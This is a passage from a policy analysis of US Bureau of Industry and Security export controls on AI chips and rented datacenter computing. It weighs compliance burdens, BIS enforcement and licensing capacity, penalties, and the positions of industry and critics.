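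Section 744.24 is much easier for small providers to comply with because of its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. An operator with 757 H100s or fewer can't exceed that, whoever its customers are, unless its site is linked to others. It doesn't have to add up its Chinese customers' computing power, but it still has to make sure it isn't renting to anyone on an American blacklist for a forbidden purpose.

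A provider can learn from identity checks who is paying and who owns the customer, but not whether the Singaporean company is training a chatbot or designing a missile. To learn that, the provider would have to inspect the customer's programs and data, which many customers would refuse.

Even basic screening raises privacy concerns. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it asks everyone, so a rule about foreigners also affects Americans. The records would show who was buying large amounts of computing power and when, which would interest hackers and competitors. Foreign customers might also worry about the US government reading the records. These concerns are strongest for individuals who rent a small server. A company leasing 1,000 H100s has much less reason to expect anonymity and has probably answered the same questions for its bank.

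### What BIS has to work with

In July, BIS's head, Kessler, told Congress that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The administration has asked for a large budget increase. The total budgets below come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the enforcement figures come from Kessler.

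| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The fiscal year 2027 request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions, with 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. But Congress doesn't always fund an administration's full request. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a request of $303 million for fiscal year 2026, and BIS received $235 million.

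Kessler also said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double it. It isn't clear how anyone worked out the right size. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last tried to make an agency-wide one in 2016.

BIS has more people abroad than it did in June 2025, when Axios reported that it had 12 export control officers and planned for 30. Kessler counted 25 officials a year later, though the counts of 12 and 25 may not cover exactly the same jobs.

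According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment and only 54 before a license decision. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it checked the buyer in person before deciding on roughly one application in 565.

Those checks covered every kind of product that BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If officials visited each of Malaysia's 117 approved datacenter projects twice a year, they would make 234 visits in that country alone, or about 13 percent of the 2025 total. Visits to enforce a facility-based control would also take longer, because officials would have to read contracts and usage logs as well as count servers.

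BIS also has to process the licenses. It reports that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, within the legal limit of 90 and about the same as in 2024. Critics compare that with 38 days in 2023. Chip applications may take longer. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025.

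BIS's average also leaves out applications that the agency hasn't finished processing, however long they have been waiting. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms that trade with China. Two-thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had waited one to two years. The sample is small, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

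### What the penalties show

BIS says civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler said in July 2026 that the year's administrative penalties were already double those of 2025.

A few large cases account for most of the penalty total. The design software company Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. In 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, more than twice the 2025 total. A third settlement, for $36 million, involved the German company Bosch. None of the three was about AI chips in a datacenter. The Supermicro prosecution is, but it hasn't reached a verdict, so we don't yet know how American courts will punish large-scale chip diversion, let alone an illegal rental.

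The maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, as it was for Applied Materials. For the seller in the running case, that would be about $120 million on a $60 million sale. A penalty of that size should concern any company with assets in the United States.

BIS's agents also have plenty of other work. The 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 included cases about a gang that smuggled stolen cars and about guns and drones sent to Mexico. Investigators have to divide their time between cases like these and a tip about, say, a datacenter in Johor.

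### Who pays for mistakes

Under the performance-only control, harmless buyers pay first. If the operator near Kuala Lumpur served only banks and waited the average 62 days for its license, it would lose up to:

2,000 × 24 × 62 × $2 ≈ $6 million in rental income

That is a tenth of the chips' price. Small orders could be exempt, but this one would have been too big even for the AI Diffusion Rule's exception.

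BIS would also get more applications, though perhaps not as many as exporters fear. If a hundred countries each generated 50 applications a year, about the number that BIS expected its changes for the UAE to save, the total would rise by 5,000, or about a sixth. Most countries buy far fewer AI chips than the UAE. Gaming cards and workstations above the threshold would generate far more applications, because shops and universities everywhere buy them.

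Buyers would face a delay, and the public would face a security risk because the Singaporean company could still rent out its 1,000 chips unless BIS added conditions about customers to the license.

Under a facility-based control, the operator does much of the work and the banks do little. The operator might reasonably turn away any customer with a Chinese shareholder, because that is cheaper than finding out whether the shareholder controls the company. A harmless Singaporean start-up with one investor in Beijing would then have trouble renting chips, and there would be no refused application on record.

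Under the facility-based control, BIS also has to look for restricted customers that license applications don't reveal. An operator won't apply for a license if it is concealing such a customer or has been deceived about who the customer is. BIS has to find both kinds of case through tips, visits, shipping data or other companies' reports. If it doesn't, honest operators bear the costs of the control and lose customers to dishonest ones.

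BIS has sometimes protected operators from the consequences of unclear rules. When it clarified the headquarters test in May 2026, BIS (2026) said that bona fide datacenter operators that were otherwise following the rules didn't have to stop using the chips they had.

### What the two sides want

The chip industry mostly asks for narrower and more predictable rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) warned that foreign customers were already avoiding American parts, even when no rule affected them, because they couldn't predict what BIS would restrict next. It also complained that uneven licensing favored some companies over others. If BIS approves one company's chip, the association wants the agency to fast-track competitors' comparable products and publish a register of what it has licensed.

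It also asked BIS to confirm that repairing or storing a licensed item at another site in the same country doesn't count as a new use. This would matter to the operator near Kuala Lumpur. Some of its 2,000 chips will always be broken, and if it needed a license to send each one to a workshop across town, it would soon be short of working servers. The request is reasonable, but BIS should want a record of every chip that leaves, because an operator could claim a chip was out for repair while sending it to Shenzhen.

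Other objections apply to any control on remote access. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that such controls would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in hostile countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that foreign governments are wary of giving Washington broad authority over a service that crosses borders.

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS was neglecting its job. She wrote that it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023, and cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. That would weaken customer screening, because an operator checking a name against an old list would get a clean result for a company that officials already distrust.

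IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends giving BIS clear authority over rented computing power and says the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud services too narrowly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve the full budget increase.

The two sides agree that licensing is slow. Warren complained about it in much the same terms as the companies in Zheng's survey, and said American firms had lost business because of it. More staff would help with both problems if BIS didn't assign them all to investigations. The request for 2027 includes 370 more enforcement positions but only 38 more engineers and technical experts on the licensing side, and Kessler said those 38 were to support enforcement.

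Both sides should also want BIS to define "headquartered". The Semiconductor Industry Association asked in 2024 whether BIS meant a simple test, such as where a company is incorporated, or a broader test of its connections. An incorporation test would let the operator check the Singaporean company in minutes, but a lab could pass it by incorporating a new parent in Singapore. A broader test would be harder to evade but would take longer to apply. If BIS left it vague, a company accused of knowing that its customer was restricted could reply that BIS hadn't explained how to determine that.
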